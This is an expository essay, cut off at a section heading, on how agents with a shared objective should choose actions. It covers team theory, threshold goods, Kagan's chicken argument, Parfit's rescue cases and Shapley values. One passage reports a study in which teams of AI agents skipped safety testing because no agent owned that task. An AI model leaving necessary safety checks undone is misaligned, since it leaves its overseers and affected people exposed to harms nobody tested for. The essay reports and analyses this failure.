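# How an agent should represent a shared objective that no single action can fully realise

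## The problem, with an example used throughout

Agents share an objective when they all want to maximise the same measure of how well things go, and that measure depends on what each of them does. A rescue crew whose members care only about getting people out comes close, as does a fleet of robots in one company's warehouse. We can write this measure as G(a1, ..., an), where ai is the i-th agent's action. A joint plan is a list of actions, one for each agent, and G assigns each joint plan a single number.

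The formal study of such groups goes back to the economist Jacob Marschak, who called them teams in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and considered them a particularly simple form of organisation. Roy Radner, who later wrote the standard book on the subject with him, describes team members as people with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information (Radner, 2018). Game theorists call the same thing a common-payoff game. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines this as a game in which every joint plan gives all players the same payoff, so the players have no conflicting interests and only have to coordinate.

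Agents share an objective only if their aims are identical, and it is easy to accept a weaker condition by mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two pairs of agents: rivals who both want a prize that only one can win, and teammates who win it together or not at all. The rivals want the same prize but have opposed interests, so only the teammates share an objective. People rarely share one completely (a footballer wants the team to win and would also like to score), but an owner who deploys many AI systems on one task can give them all the same goal.

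### Why the objective is not enough

Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example is two drivers heading towards each other in a country without traffic rules. G is 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. G ranks joint plans, but each driver chooses only one action in the plan, so G alone doesn't determine how good it is for one driver to keep right. Keeping right is worth 1 if the other driver also keeps right and 0 if not, and the same goes for keeping left.

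Someone who could steer both cars would have no trouble. As *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* points out, a finite game with common payoffs always has a joint plan that gives every agent the highest achievable payoff. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, accepts treating a team as one decision-maker when a central planner controls it, but not when the agents choose or learn separately. Merging the agents into one preserves the best achievable value of G but loses the information about which of several best plans each agent will pick.

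So an agent needs something more definite than G to act on. Here, a representation of the objective is the quantity or plan that the agent consults when it chooses or, for a learning system, that its designers train it on. Changing the representation does not change the agent's goal. Two agents can share the same G while one chooses by what its action will change and the other by its role in a joint plan, and they may act differently on the same facts.

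Hammond and colleagues largely accept that the agents could solve this problem by talking. If agents with the same preferences can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the others can act accordingly, since the speaker gains nothing by lying and the listeners gain nothing by deviating. Two drivers with radios could coordinate this way. The problem remains when decisions take a split second, when sending messages takes too many resources, or when nobody has noticed that there is anything to agree on.

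### Not the free-rider problem

Most writing about groups that fail to produce what they all want is about free-riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes its usual conditions: each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, contributors give up more than they get back from their own contributions, and one person's choice has little effect on what the others do. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to the rest. The entry distinguishes this from coordination problems, where the obstacle is a lack of information rather than conflicting interests. For example, two people who both want to meet agree to do so at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's.

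The two problems often occur together, so people treat them as one. David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, for two reasons: a thousand people would find it hard "to concert so complicated a design", and each would look for an excuse to push the trouble and expense onto the others. If all thousand were perfectly public-spirited, only the first reason would remain.

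### Four ways contributions combine

How hard the problem is depends on how individual acts combine into a result. In the simplest case, each act adds a fixed amount to the result, whatever the other agents do. Each agent can then work out its best act without considering the others, and if all agents do so, they reach the best joint plan.

With diminishing returns, each contribution adds less than the one before. The first few searchers on a hillside cover most of the likely ground, and the fortieth walks where others have walked. In the extreme case, which *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) calls the best-shot rule, only the largest single contribution counts, as when any one person's effort might secure the only prize that matters.

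A threshold good is a result that occurs only if enough agents contribute, and contributions beyond that number add nothing. For example, three people can lift a beam that is too heavy for two, and a fourth person is not needed.

In matching cases, the acts have to fit one another, like the drivers' choice of side. Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule is a graded version of matching, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. The result equals the smallest contribution, so effort beyond the lowest level in the group achieves nothing.

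The table gives G for three agents under each rule. In the first three rows, each contribution uses resources worth 2, and G already includes this loss. In the last row, the columns give the number of agents who choose right rather than left, and neither choice uses any resources.

| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up: each contribution brings 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diminishing returns: the first brings 5, the second 3, the third 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
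| Threshold: 8 arrives once two contribute | 0 | -2 | 4 | 2 |
| Matching: 8 arrives if all three choose the same side | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Under diminishing returns, the agents may be unsure who should stand aside, but they cannot get stuck at zero, because any one of them can raise G from there by contributing. Under matching, there are two perfect plans, and the danger is that the agents mix them. The threshold row is the awkward case because it has several best plans and the agents can also get stuck.

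Real tasks mix the rules. One game in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), a test of teams of language models, pays out only if every group's production reaches 50. That is a threshold inside each group and a weakest link between groups. (Its players also pay for their own effort, so they do not share everything.)

### Three agents and a threshold

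In the threshold row, each of three agents may contribute or not. The result is worth 8 if at least two of them do, and each contribution uses resources worth 2 to the same objective. G is 0 with no contributors and -2 with one, since a single contribution uses resources without producing the result. G is 8 - 4 = 4 with two contributors and 8 - 6 = 2 with three, because the third contribution uses resources without improving the result.

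These costs come out of the common objective, so free-riding doesn't arise in the example. Suppose instead that each agent received the 8 for itself and bore its own cost of 2. With two contributors, each contributor would end up with 6 and the third agent with 8, so everyone would prefer to be the third. This would still differ from the standard free-rider problem, in which not contributing is best for an agent whatever the others do. According to Sollars (2003), Jean Hampton argued that goods produced in a single step put people in a "battle of the sexes", a game in which everyone wants to coordinate but they disagree about the terms. When the agents share G, this disagreement also disappears, because all three rank every outcome alike and are indifferent to which two contribute.

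From where one agent stands, the example looks like this:

| Other agents who contribute | G if this agent contributes | G if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | -2 | 0 |
| One | 4 | -2 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

The better act changes twice as you read down the table, so even an agent that knows G perfectly and cares about nothing else cannot tell what to do until it has some view about the other two.

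Two standards for a joint plan now come apart. A plan is team-optimal if no other joint plan beats it on G. It is person-by-person optimal if no agent can improve it by changing only its own action. Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, state both for a cost that the team wants to keep low. Turned round for a G that the team wants high, a plan a* is team-optimal when

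G(a*) ≥ G(a) for every joint plan a,

and person-by-person optimal when

G(a*) ≥ G(a* with agent i's action replaced by b) for every agent i and every action b open to it.

The second condition is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, applied to agents with one payoff between them.

The example has eight joint plans. The three with exactly two contributors are team-optimal, with G = 4. They are also person-by-person optimal, since G falls to -2 if a contributor withdraws and to 2 if the third agent joins. The plan with all three contributing is neither team-optimal nor person-by-person optimal, because any one of them could raise G from 2 to 4 by stopping. The three plans with a lone contributor are also neither, because that agent could raise G from -2 to 0 by stopping, and either of the others could raise it to 4 by joining.

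The remaining plan, in which nobody contributes, has a G of 0, so it is not team-optimal. But it is person-by-person optimal, because G drops to -2 if any one agent switches to contributing. All three agents would prefer 4 and know how to reach it, but each correctly concludes that, given what the others are doing, contributing would make things worse. To improve on 0, two of them have to switch together. Donald Regan's case of two people with a button each, which philosophers have discussed widely, has the same structure.

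In general, as *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) notes, every team-optimal plan is person-by-person optimal, but not every person-by-person optimal plan is team-optimal. A group whose members each check only their own action may therefore judge a bad plan to be good. Radner proved that in certain convex problems, every person-by-person optimal plan is also team-optimal.

### Failures among agents with one aim

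Capable agents often fail to find the good plan on their own. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two learners that share a reward on a small grid. The best meeting place carries a penalty of -10 if the partner strays to a neighbouring square, while a worse meeting place carries less risk. Learners that maximise average reward tend to settle on the worse one. This choice is reasonable while the partner's behaviour is still noisy, just as staying out is reasonable for an agent who expects nobody else to contribute. Once both have settled there, neither has a reason to leave.

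Agents that reason in words also have trouble. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired language models in a game with a single joint reward. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, can guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove the wall, which subtracts 5 points, or signal by leaving a light on or off, which subtracts nothing. Either player can also quit for a small guaranteed reward. If they had agreed on a code, signalling would earn the full 10. Without one, Bob has an even chance of guessing right after a signal, for an average of 0, so the best policy is to remove the wall and earn 5.

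The models had information that they would have to work with other models, but their mixed pairs still scored well below 5. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither code was better, then decided that "on" would usually mean cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning of "on". Using more capable models does not reliably fix this. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

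*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that reasoning alike helps copies of a single model when they have to do the same thing and hurts them when they have to do different things. In the three-agent example, the agents have to act differently to get 4. If three identical agents have nothing to distinguish them and do not randomise, they either all contribute and get 2 or all stay out and get 0. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) gives a starker case with ten robots. They earn 1 if all of them choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. When the bonus is small enough, robots that must all follow the same rule do best to give it up and choose a.

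A team can also fail because nobody takes on a necessary task. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), single agents scored about 24 percentage points higher on safety than teams of agents. Most of the gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for whether anyone had tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it. Putting one agent in charge of safety restored the missing checks. The checks could be missed without any agent gaining from it, because no particular agent was responsible for them.

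### Five ways to represent the objective

An agent that wants G to be high, but cannot tell from G which action to take, might use any of the following to choose.

- Its own difference, which is G with its act minus G with a stated alternative, while the others keep to what they are doing.
- Its share, which is the part of the total result credited to it under a scheme whose parts add up to the whole.
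- Its part in a joint plan, which it finds by asking "what should we do?", working out the best plan for the group and doing what that plan assigns to it.
- A rule for everyone, by which it chooses the action that would be best if everyone in the same position chose it too.
- The help it gives, meaning the useful part its act could play in bringing the result about, which Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, holds an act can play without by itself making the difference.

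## Judging an act by the difference it makes to the whole

One way for an agent to choose is to keep the whole of G in view and go by its own difference, the change that its act makes to G while the others' acts stay fixed. The agent usually doesn't know what the others are doing, so it has to average over the possibilities. Let x be a list of what the others might do, and P(x) the probability that the agent gives to it. The expected own difference of act a, compared with alternative b, is then

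D(a, b) = Σ P(x) × [G(a, x) − G(b, x)],

summed over every possible x. The agent should do whichever act scores highest.

The choice of b does not affect the ranking of acts, because changing b raises or lowers every act's score by the same amount. The act with the highest expected own difference is therefore always the act with the highest expected G. Subtracting G(b, x) only removes what would have happened anyway. However, the formula uses the same P(x) for both acts, which assumes that the others' choices do not depend on the agent's own. That assumption is doubtful when the agents think alike.

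Most of the argument about this view comes from consequentialist moral philosophers, who judge an act by how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Their G is the good of everyone affected, and the people in their examples often don't share that objective, such as a shopper who buys a chicken with no aim of helping chickens. The same calculation applies to an agent who does want G to be high. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, Chappell (2013) says that when many people together do harm, either many of their acts each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and the expected effect of each act is about the same in both cases. In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) applies the view to greenhouse gases and argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm.

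### Every twenty-fifth chicken

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, starts from a case that seems to refute the view that an act is bad only when it makes things worse. Thousands of factories release a toxin from chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Many people fall ill, yet each owner can apparently say that one molecule more or less makes no difference to anyone's health. On this view, none of the owners seems to have done anything bad.

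Kagan answers that some of these acts do make a difference, and that nobody knows in advance which. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference between one order and the next, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is

(1/25) × 25 + (24/25) × 0 = 1 chicken.

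If a butcher orders chickens in crates of T, a customer who buys one chicken has a 1 in T chance of causing an order of T. The expected order is therefore one chicken, whatever the size of the crate, just as it would be if the butcher phoned the farm after every sale. Similarly, if n people act and a single threshold brings about the whole harm, Kagan gives each of them a 1/n chance of triggering it, and so an expected harm of 1/n of the total.

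Kagan points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether the buyer was the twenty-fifth customer. If exactly 25 people buy, the butcher would not have placed the order had any one of them stayed at home. When 150 people buy, he orders six crates, but would have ordered five had any one of them not bought. When 67 people buy, he orders two crates, and would have ordered two for 66 sales as well. So the differences that individual buyers make need not add up to the total result. With 150 buyers they add up to 150 × 25 = 3,750 chickens, although the butcher ordered only 150, and with 67 buyers they add up to zero, although he ordered 50.

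### What the agent believes about the others

In the example with three agents, contributing raises G by 6 if exactly one other agent contributes, because it takes G from -2 to 4. If neither of the others contributes, or if both do, it lowers G by 2. Let p be the probability that exactly one of them does. The expected own difference of contributing rather than staying out is

6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2,

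which is positive when p is above 1/4.

If the agent thinks that each of the other two will independently contribute with probability q, then p = 2q(1 − q).

| Chance that each of the others contributes (q) | Chance that exactly one does (p) | Expected own difference of contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | -0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | -0.56 |

Contributing is worthwhile when q is between about 0.15 and 0.85. The agent does not contribute when q is lower, because the group will probably miss the threshold even with its help, or when q is higher, because the others will probably reach the threshold without it.

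The advice therefore depends entirely on what the agent believes about the others, and the formula doesn't specify what it should believe. If all three agents put q at 0.5, all three contribute, and G is 2 when it could have been 4. If all three put q at 0.1, nobody contributes and G is 0. Each agent's low expectation of the others then proves correct, so none has a reason to revise it.

### When others have already done enough

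Sometimes an agent does know what the others will do. Kagan imagines a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today and that orders go out at multiples of 25. A sixty-seventh purchase would then change nothing, and Kagan accepts that there is no consequentialist objection to it (setting aside any influence on other shoppers). This is the right answer for agents with a common aim. Once two of the three agents are sure to contribute, a third contribution uses up 2 and adds nothing.

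Chappell (2020), in *When is inefficacy objectionable*, argues that the strongest reasons for one consequentialist not to bother are equally reasons for all of them together not to bother. That fits the spare third contributor, but not an agent who correctly expects nobody else to contribute. This agent does best to stay out, even though the three as a group would do best if two of them contributed.

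A harder version of the problem involves large acts. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who thinks nobody should develop chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, another scientist will do the same work. George's choice therefore makes no difference, and appealing to a small chance of making one doesn't help, because the work is certain to go ahead. Emissions under a cap work similarly. If one household uses less energy, firms need fewer permits to supply it, and other firms buy those permits and emit the same amount. Venkatesh thinks these cases remain a problem for consequentialists even if they can answer every other objection.

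When a task is useful and the agents share an aim, a willing replacement helps by freeing the first agent to do something else. But the agent may wrongly believe that someone else will do the task, as when every member of a team leaves the safety check to somebody else.

### Buffers

In the chicken argument, the customer has a 1 in 25 chance of being decisive because she has no idea how many chickens have sold. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people often know more than that. In his example, Richard sells paper T-shirts. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next time. The 18,001st sale in a month would therefore add 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to add one shirt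 in expectation, its chance of being decisive would have to be 1 in 5,000, and Richard's sales record shows that the chance is far lower. If monthly sales followed a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, a single purchase would add less than a ten-millionth of a shirt in expectation.

So the average effect of everyone's purchases may differ from the expected effect of the next purchase. Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's. Wholesalers and supermarkets sell old meat for dog food or animal feed, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand. A little slack is enough if it is reliable. Even if one purchase changed the price of cattle by a cent, herd sizes would barely change, because ranchers mostly raise as many animals as their land and budget allow.

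Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and crossing a rarer threshold generally brings a bigger change. He also objects to looking at a single season, because lower profits this year leave ranchers with less capital next year and may push some into raising sheep. Above all, Budolfson's reader knows exactly where Richard's threshold is and how many shirts he sells, whereas not even industry experts could say where the long-run thresholds for chickens lie. Voting is different, because polls show roughly how close the race is. The expected effect can also fall a long way before the verdict changes. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, buying a chicken is hard to justify even if it raises expected production by only about a hundredth of a chicken. Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky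 on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, adds that a shopper can rely on buffers only if total demand is predictable, and it may not be while a social movement is urging people to stop buying.

Budolfson is right, and Hedden concedes, that no argument can show without empirical evidence that the expected effect equals the average effect. Whether the two are roughly equal for chickens depends on supply chains, which neither Budolfson nor Hedden measures.

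Members of a team will often be in the same position as Richard's customers, since they can see the stock levels and each other's plans. This information doesn't make their acts less effective overall. A customer without it expects her purchase to add one chicken. If she learned the day's total, she would find that her purchase adds none in 24 cases out of 25 and adds 25 in the remaining case, which still averages one. Kagan imagines a butcher's counter with a light that flashes yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. Shoppers have no such light, but a team can set up a similar signal so that its members can save their effort for when it will make a difference.

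### The average donation and the next one

For charities, too, the average benefit per dollar can differ from the benefit of the next dollar. Effective altruism is a movement that urges donors to give where the evidence shows that money does the most good. Its evaluators typically divide a programme's total benefit by its total cost, or the latest change in benefit by the latest change in cost, and assume that the next dollar will do about as well. Côté and Steuwer (2022) call this "myopic marginalism" in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*.

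Judging the next contribution by the effect of the last one works for insecticide-treated bednets, where one more net does about as much good as the one before. It fails when benefits arrive only once enough contributions have been made. In one example, a farmer called Mnemosyne has to clear lumps of hardened magma that take two people to lift. One worker lifts nothing. If Mnemosyne concluded from this that a second worker would also lift nothing, she would never hire anyone.

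Both of the evaluators' methods fail in the three-agent example. With two contributors, G is 4, an average of 2 each, and the second contributor raises G by 6. Adding the third lowers G by 2.

Côté and Steuwer are worried about cases involving harmful customs. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Female genital mutilation persists partly because a family that refuses while everyone else conforms damages its daughter's chances of marriage. The first families to refuse are therefore worse off, and the whole benefit comes from the refusal that makes the minority large enough to end the custom. A charity that works against such a custom could show poor returns on every donation until the one that ends it.

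An evaluator who knows where the threshold lies can allow for it, as with the fixed cost of a water treatment plant. But nobody knows how many refusals it will take to change a custom, and past cases are too few and too different to give a reliable estimate. Côté and Steuwer report a fair defence of the evaluators. By one count, up to 75% of the social programmes that researchers tested had no measurable good effect, so a charity without measurable results may just be failing. Côté and Steuwer reply that finding no success isn't evidence that there was none if the method would have missed this kind of success. They accept that donors may prefer the safer option, but deny that they are rationally required to.

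None of this counts against expected own difference as a standard. To apply it, a donor multiplies the chance of reaching the tipping point by the benefit of reaching it, but she has little evidence from which to estimate that chance.

### One Sunday drive

Climate change has an enormous total effect, but the effect of each act is deeply uncertain. In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately well. For one drive in a large car, Venkatesh cites Broome's estimate of about a dollar's worth of harm.

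Nefsky doubts that such figures hold for single acts. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she takes up an argument of Budolfson's: if a drive pushes emissions over some threshold, everyone else's emissions would have done so a moment later anyway. Broome answers that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a moment's difference can change where a storm forms. But Nefsky points out that it could as easily change things for the better, and these chances cancel out. She finds one way a drive could still do harm. If global emissions peak exactly at a threshold and then decline, every drive before the peak made a difference. This is very unlikely, and the expected harm could be too small to outweigh even a mild pleasure.

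*Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023) reports that Broome accepts that the drive is about as likely to do good as harm, and that he bases its expected harm on the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the average damage that emissions do. This again infers the expected harm of a single act from an average, which requires evidence that the two are close. Bakshi's own objection is that the argument would also forbid taking a breath that one could painlessly skip. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a minute expected harm gives only a minute reason, which almost any inconvenience would outweigh, including the bother of thinking about it.

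Nefsky also raises an objection that holds even if Broome's calculation is correct. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, hardly travels and very occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Suppose that one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment. If Lavish's drive is wrong according to the calculation, so is Green's. Most people would judge the two women differently, so the view is incomplete as an account of personal obligation. It still works as a way of ranking acts by their effect on G, because the two drives have the same effect and should rank equally.

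### Drops of Water

All the replies so far depend on some act making a difference that matters. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which no act seems to. In Nefsky's adaptation, which Venkatesh quotes, ten thousand men in the desert are suffering from intensely painful thirst. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. The cart will go out into the desert, and the men will share the water equally. If everyone pours in a pint, each man gets a pint and his suffering ends. But a single pint gives each man only one ten-thousandth of a pint, no more than a drop, which is too little to change how anyone feels. So it seems that nobody has a reason to pour, however many others do.

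Kagan denies that there can be such a case, using the example of a torture machine, also adapted from Parfit. The machine has a thousand switches, and each adds so little current that the victim supposedly can't feel it. The victim says he is not in pain when no switches are on, but says he is when all thousand are on. If every step felt exactly like the one before, he would have to give the same answer throughout. So at least one switch changes how he feels, and an agent who doesn't know which one has a chance of flipping it. Kagan concludes that all cases of this sort are like the butcher's, with thresholds that nobody can see.

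Nefsky rejected this argument. One of her objections is that it resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet removing all of them does. That paradox has no agreed solution, so Kagan can't use it to show that his opponents are wrong. She also objects that the victim's answers may change without any change in what he feels, for instance because his body is registering tissue damage. *What Is the Point of Helping?*, which retells Parfit's story with wounded people in place of thirsty men, treats Nefsky's objections as decisive. Nefsky's own solution is that a person can help to relieve the thirst without making a difference to it.

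Hedden agrees that Kagan's argument has gaps and offers a better one. If state A is exactly as painful as state B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. A series of states that are each exactly as painful as the last therefore can't lead from no pain to agony. But someone may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still easily tell A from C, so the victim may fail to notice a real difference in pain. Hedden adds that an animal that can't compare its own pains would still be worse off in severe pain than in slight pain.

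His argument is especially strong when, as here, G is a single number. Write G(k) for its value with k pints in the cart, leaving aside any cost of giving. The effects of the successive pints add up to the whole:

[G(1) − G(0)] + [G(2) − G(1)] + ... + [G(n) − G(n − 1)] = G(n) − G(0).

If the total is above zero, at least one of the steps that add up to it must be too. If an agent thinks the number of other givers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1, the expected difference made by their own gift is exactly [G(n) − G(0)]/n. With ten thousand men and ten thousand pints, pouring in one pint is worth as much in expectation as ending one man's thirst.

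Anyone who accepts that suffering can be measured on such a scale has thus already answered Nefsky. She could still deny that it can, as her example about fairness suggests. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a supply of water, and giving one of them a few more drops doesn't seem to make the division any less fair. Hedden replies that "exactly as fair as" works like "exactly as painful as", so as drops are added, the division must become less fair at some point. In practice, the question is settled for a designer who has to write down a G for a team of machines, because the machines need a number. The chance of making a difference still depends on an agent's beliefs about the others. An agent who is sure that about six thousand others will pour should consider only the effect of adding one more pint to about that many.

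Hedden does find one kind of case to which the argument doesn't apply. Suppose that each switch makes the pain slightly stronger but also changes its type, from throbbing to burning or back. Suppose also that a slightly stronger pain of one type is neither better nor worse than a weaker pain of the other, nor exactly as bad. Then no single switch makes things worse, although all of them together clearly do. A single number can't represent such a ranking, so it falls outside G as defined here. Even in this case, an agent who thinks that every number of other switches being flipped is equally likely has a reason not to flip. The results in between are equally likely either way, so the only difference is that flipping replaces a chance of the best result with an equal chance of the worst.

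In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell lists the mistakes that lead people to think that a group can do harm when no member makes any difference:

- They round a tiny chance of a huge effect down to no chance.
- They say that a system responds only to large changes, although enough small changes make a large one.
- They judge every step by the first. In the three-agent example, the first contribution lowers G by 2 and the second raises it by 6.
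- They take a vague word for a vague fact. "Healthy" has no sharp boundary for a stock of fish, but the number of fish does fall by one with each catch.
- They infer from the role of luck that there is no threshold, when luck only affects where the threshold is.

The list is an effective reply to the claim that single acts make no difference, but Budolfson makes none of the listed mistakes in his T-shirt example. He states the threshold, multiplies the tiny chance that one act crosses it by the large effect, and still finds that the expected effect is close to zero.

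In another of Nefsky's variants, a thousand torturers share a single victim, and each torturer who takes part gets a pleasant back massage. Each adds only a fraction of a barely noticeable pain, so the massage seems to outweigh it. Chappell replies that a small pain lasting for decades could easily outweigh a brief massage. If it doesn't, then the massages together also outweigh the victim's total pain. That may be a reason to reject a G that simply adds up benefits and harms, but each act still makes a difference to G.

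### Infinitely many agents

Adding up successive contributions reaches a last step only if the group is finite. Hedden describes infinitely many people, each with a switch. If finitely many flip their switches, everyone spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone spends it in hell. One switch can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person makes exactly zero difference, whatever the others do. An agent who considers only the expected difference their own act makes therefore has no reason to leave the switch alone. Hedden is willing to accept this, since few people have firm views about what anyone ought to do in such a case.

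He mentions a related puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that is worse for the view. Each person has a slice of apple instead of a switch, and eating it is a small pleasure. Each does better by eating, whatever the others do, but if they all eat, they all go to hell. This group has no team-optimal plan either, because whenever finitely many people eat, it would be slightly better if one more did.

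## Counting one's share of the total

Own differences need not add up to the total, as the chicken buyers showed, so they can't be used to account for it. In the three-agent example, when two agents contribute, G is 4, but each has an own difference of 6. Sempere gives an example with money in *Shapley values*. Suppose that saving one life takes a charity that hands out bednets, an evaluator that recommends the charity, a philosopher who makes such giving popular and a donor. Each spends $5,000 and can truthfully report that this money made the difference between life and death, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000.

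The agents' claims would add up to the value of the result if they divided it among themselves. The simplest rule is an equal split: when k agents together produce a result worth V, each counts V/k as its own doing. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called this the share-of-the-total view and listed it first among five mistakes in moral mathematics.

People still reason this way. Leif Wenar, a philosopher critical of effective altruism, asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria, when other people developed the nets and the boy's mother chose to use one. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) quotes him as an example of an error that Parfit had exposed four decades earlier. A reader replied that Wenar was discussing how to divide credit, not how to decide what to do. Much of the dispute about shares comes from confusing these two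 questions.

### Five rescuers and a hundred miners

In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform is enough to raise the lift that will save them. One rescuer could join three others on the platform, or go elsewhere and save ten people whom nobody else can reach. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place. If all five stand on the platform, her equal share is 100/5 = 20 lives. On the share view, she should therefore join the others, because twenty is more than ten. But the ten people would then die, even though the other four could have saved the miners without her.

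The view gets this case right if she also subtracts what the other rescuers' shares lose by her joining. She cuts the share of each of the other four from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 20. Subtracting that from her own share of 20 leaves nothing, so she should go and save the ten. This correction is not enough in the Second Rescue Mission, where only four people can reach the platform, all four are necessary, and she could save fifty others by herself. Her share of the hundred is 25, so she would leave, and fifty more people would die than if she had stayed. To get this case right, she must also add the 75 lives by which she raises the other three rescuers' shares. Her total is then 100, the number of miners who would die if she left.

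After both repairs, each of the four rescuers counts as saving a hundred people, so, as Parfit points out, nothing remains of the idea of a share. The same would happen under any rule that makes the shares add up to the total, because an agent's own share plus every change it causes in the other shares equals the change in the total.

### The Shapley value

Equal division also gives credit crudely, since someone the group could not do without gets no more than someone who merely stood on the platform. Lloyd Shapley introduced a finer rule in 1953. In *Shapley Value*, Hart (2008) describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game.

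Let v(S) be the value that a group S would produce without anyone else, with v = 0 for the empty group. Imagine the n agents arriving one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which its arrival raises v. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of arrival:

φi = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

summed over every group S that leaves out agent i. Here |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

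In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation (O) has a post to fill, and two qualified applicants (A and B) would otherwise be idle. Filling the post is worth 100 and takes only one applicant.

| Order of arrival | Credit to O | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| O, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, O, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, O | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, O, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
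| B, A, O | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The organisation's own difference is 100 and each applicant's is zero, because either could replace the other. With more applicants the organisation's share grows, reaching 87.5 when there are seven. (Sempere gives 85.7, which is the figure for six.)

In the three-agent threshold case, leaving costs aside, the second agent to contribute always adds the full 8. Each agent comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of (2 × 8)/6 = 8/3.

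Shapley derived the rule from conditions that a fair division should meet. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* there are three:

- Efficiency: the parts add up to the total, and an agent who never changes what any group achieves gets nothing.
- Symmetry: swapping the agents' names swaps their shares, so two agents who contribute alike receive alike.
- Linearity: if the values of two games are added together, each agent's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

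Only the Shapley value meets all three. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) shows that the third condition can be replaced by a more intuitive one, that an agent's share must not fall if its contribution to every possible group rises or stays the same. Only the Shapley value meets this condition along with symmetry and the requirement that the parts add up. In place of the new condition, Young's proof uses only the weaker one that an agent's share depends solely on its own contributions to the various groups. So an agent's Shapley value is an average of its own differences over every group that could have formed, whereas an agent going by its expected own difference weights each group by how likely that group is to be there.

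### The case for choosing by share

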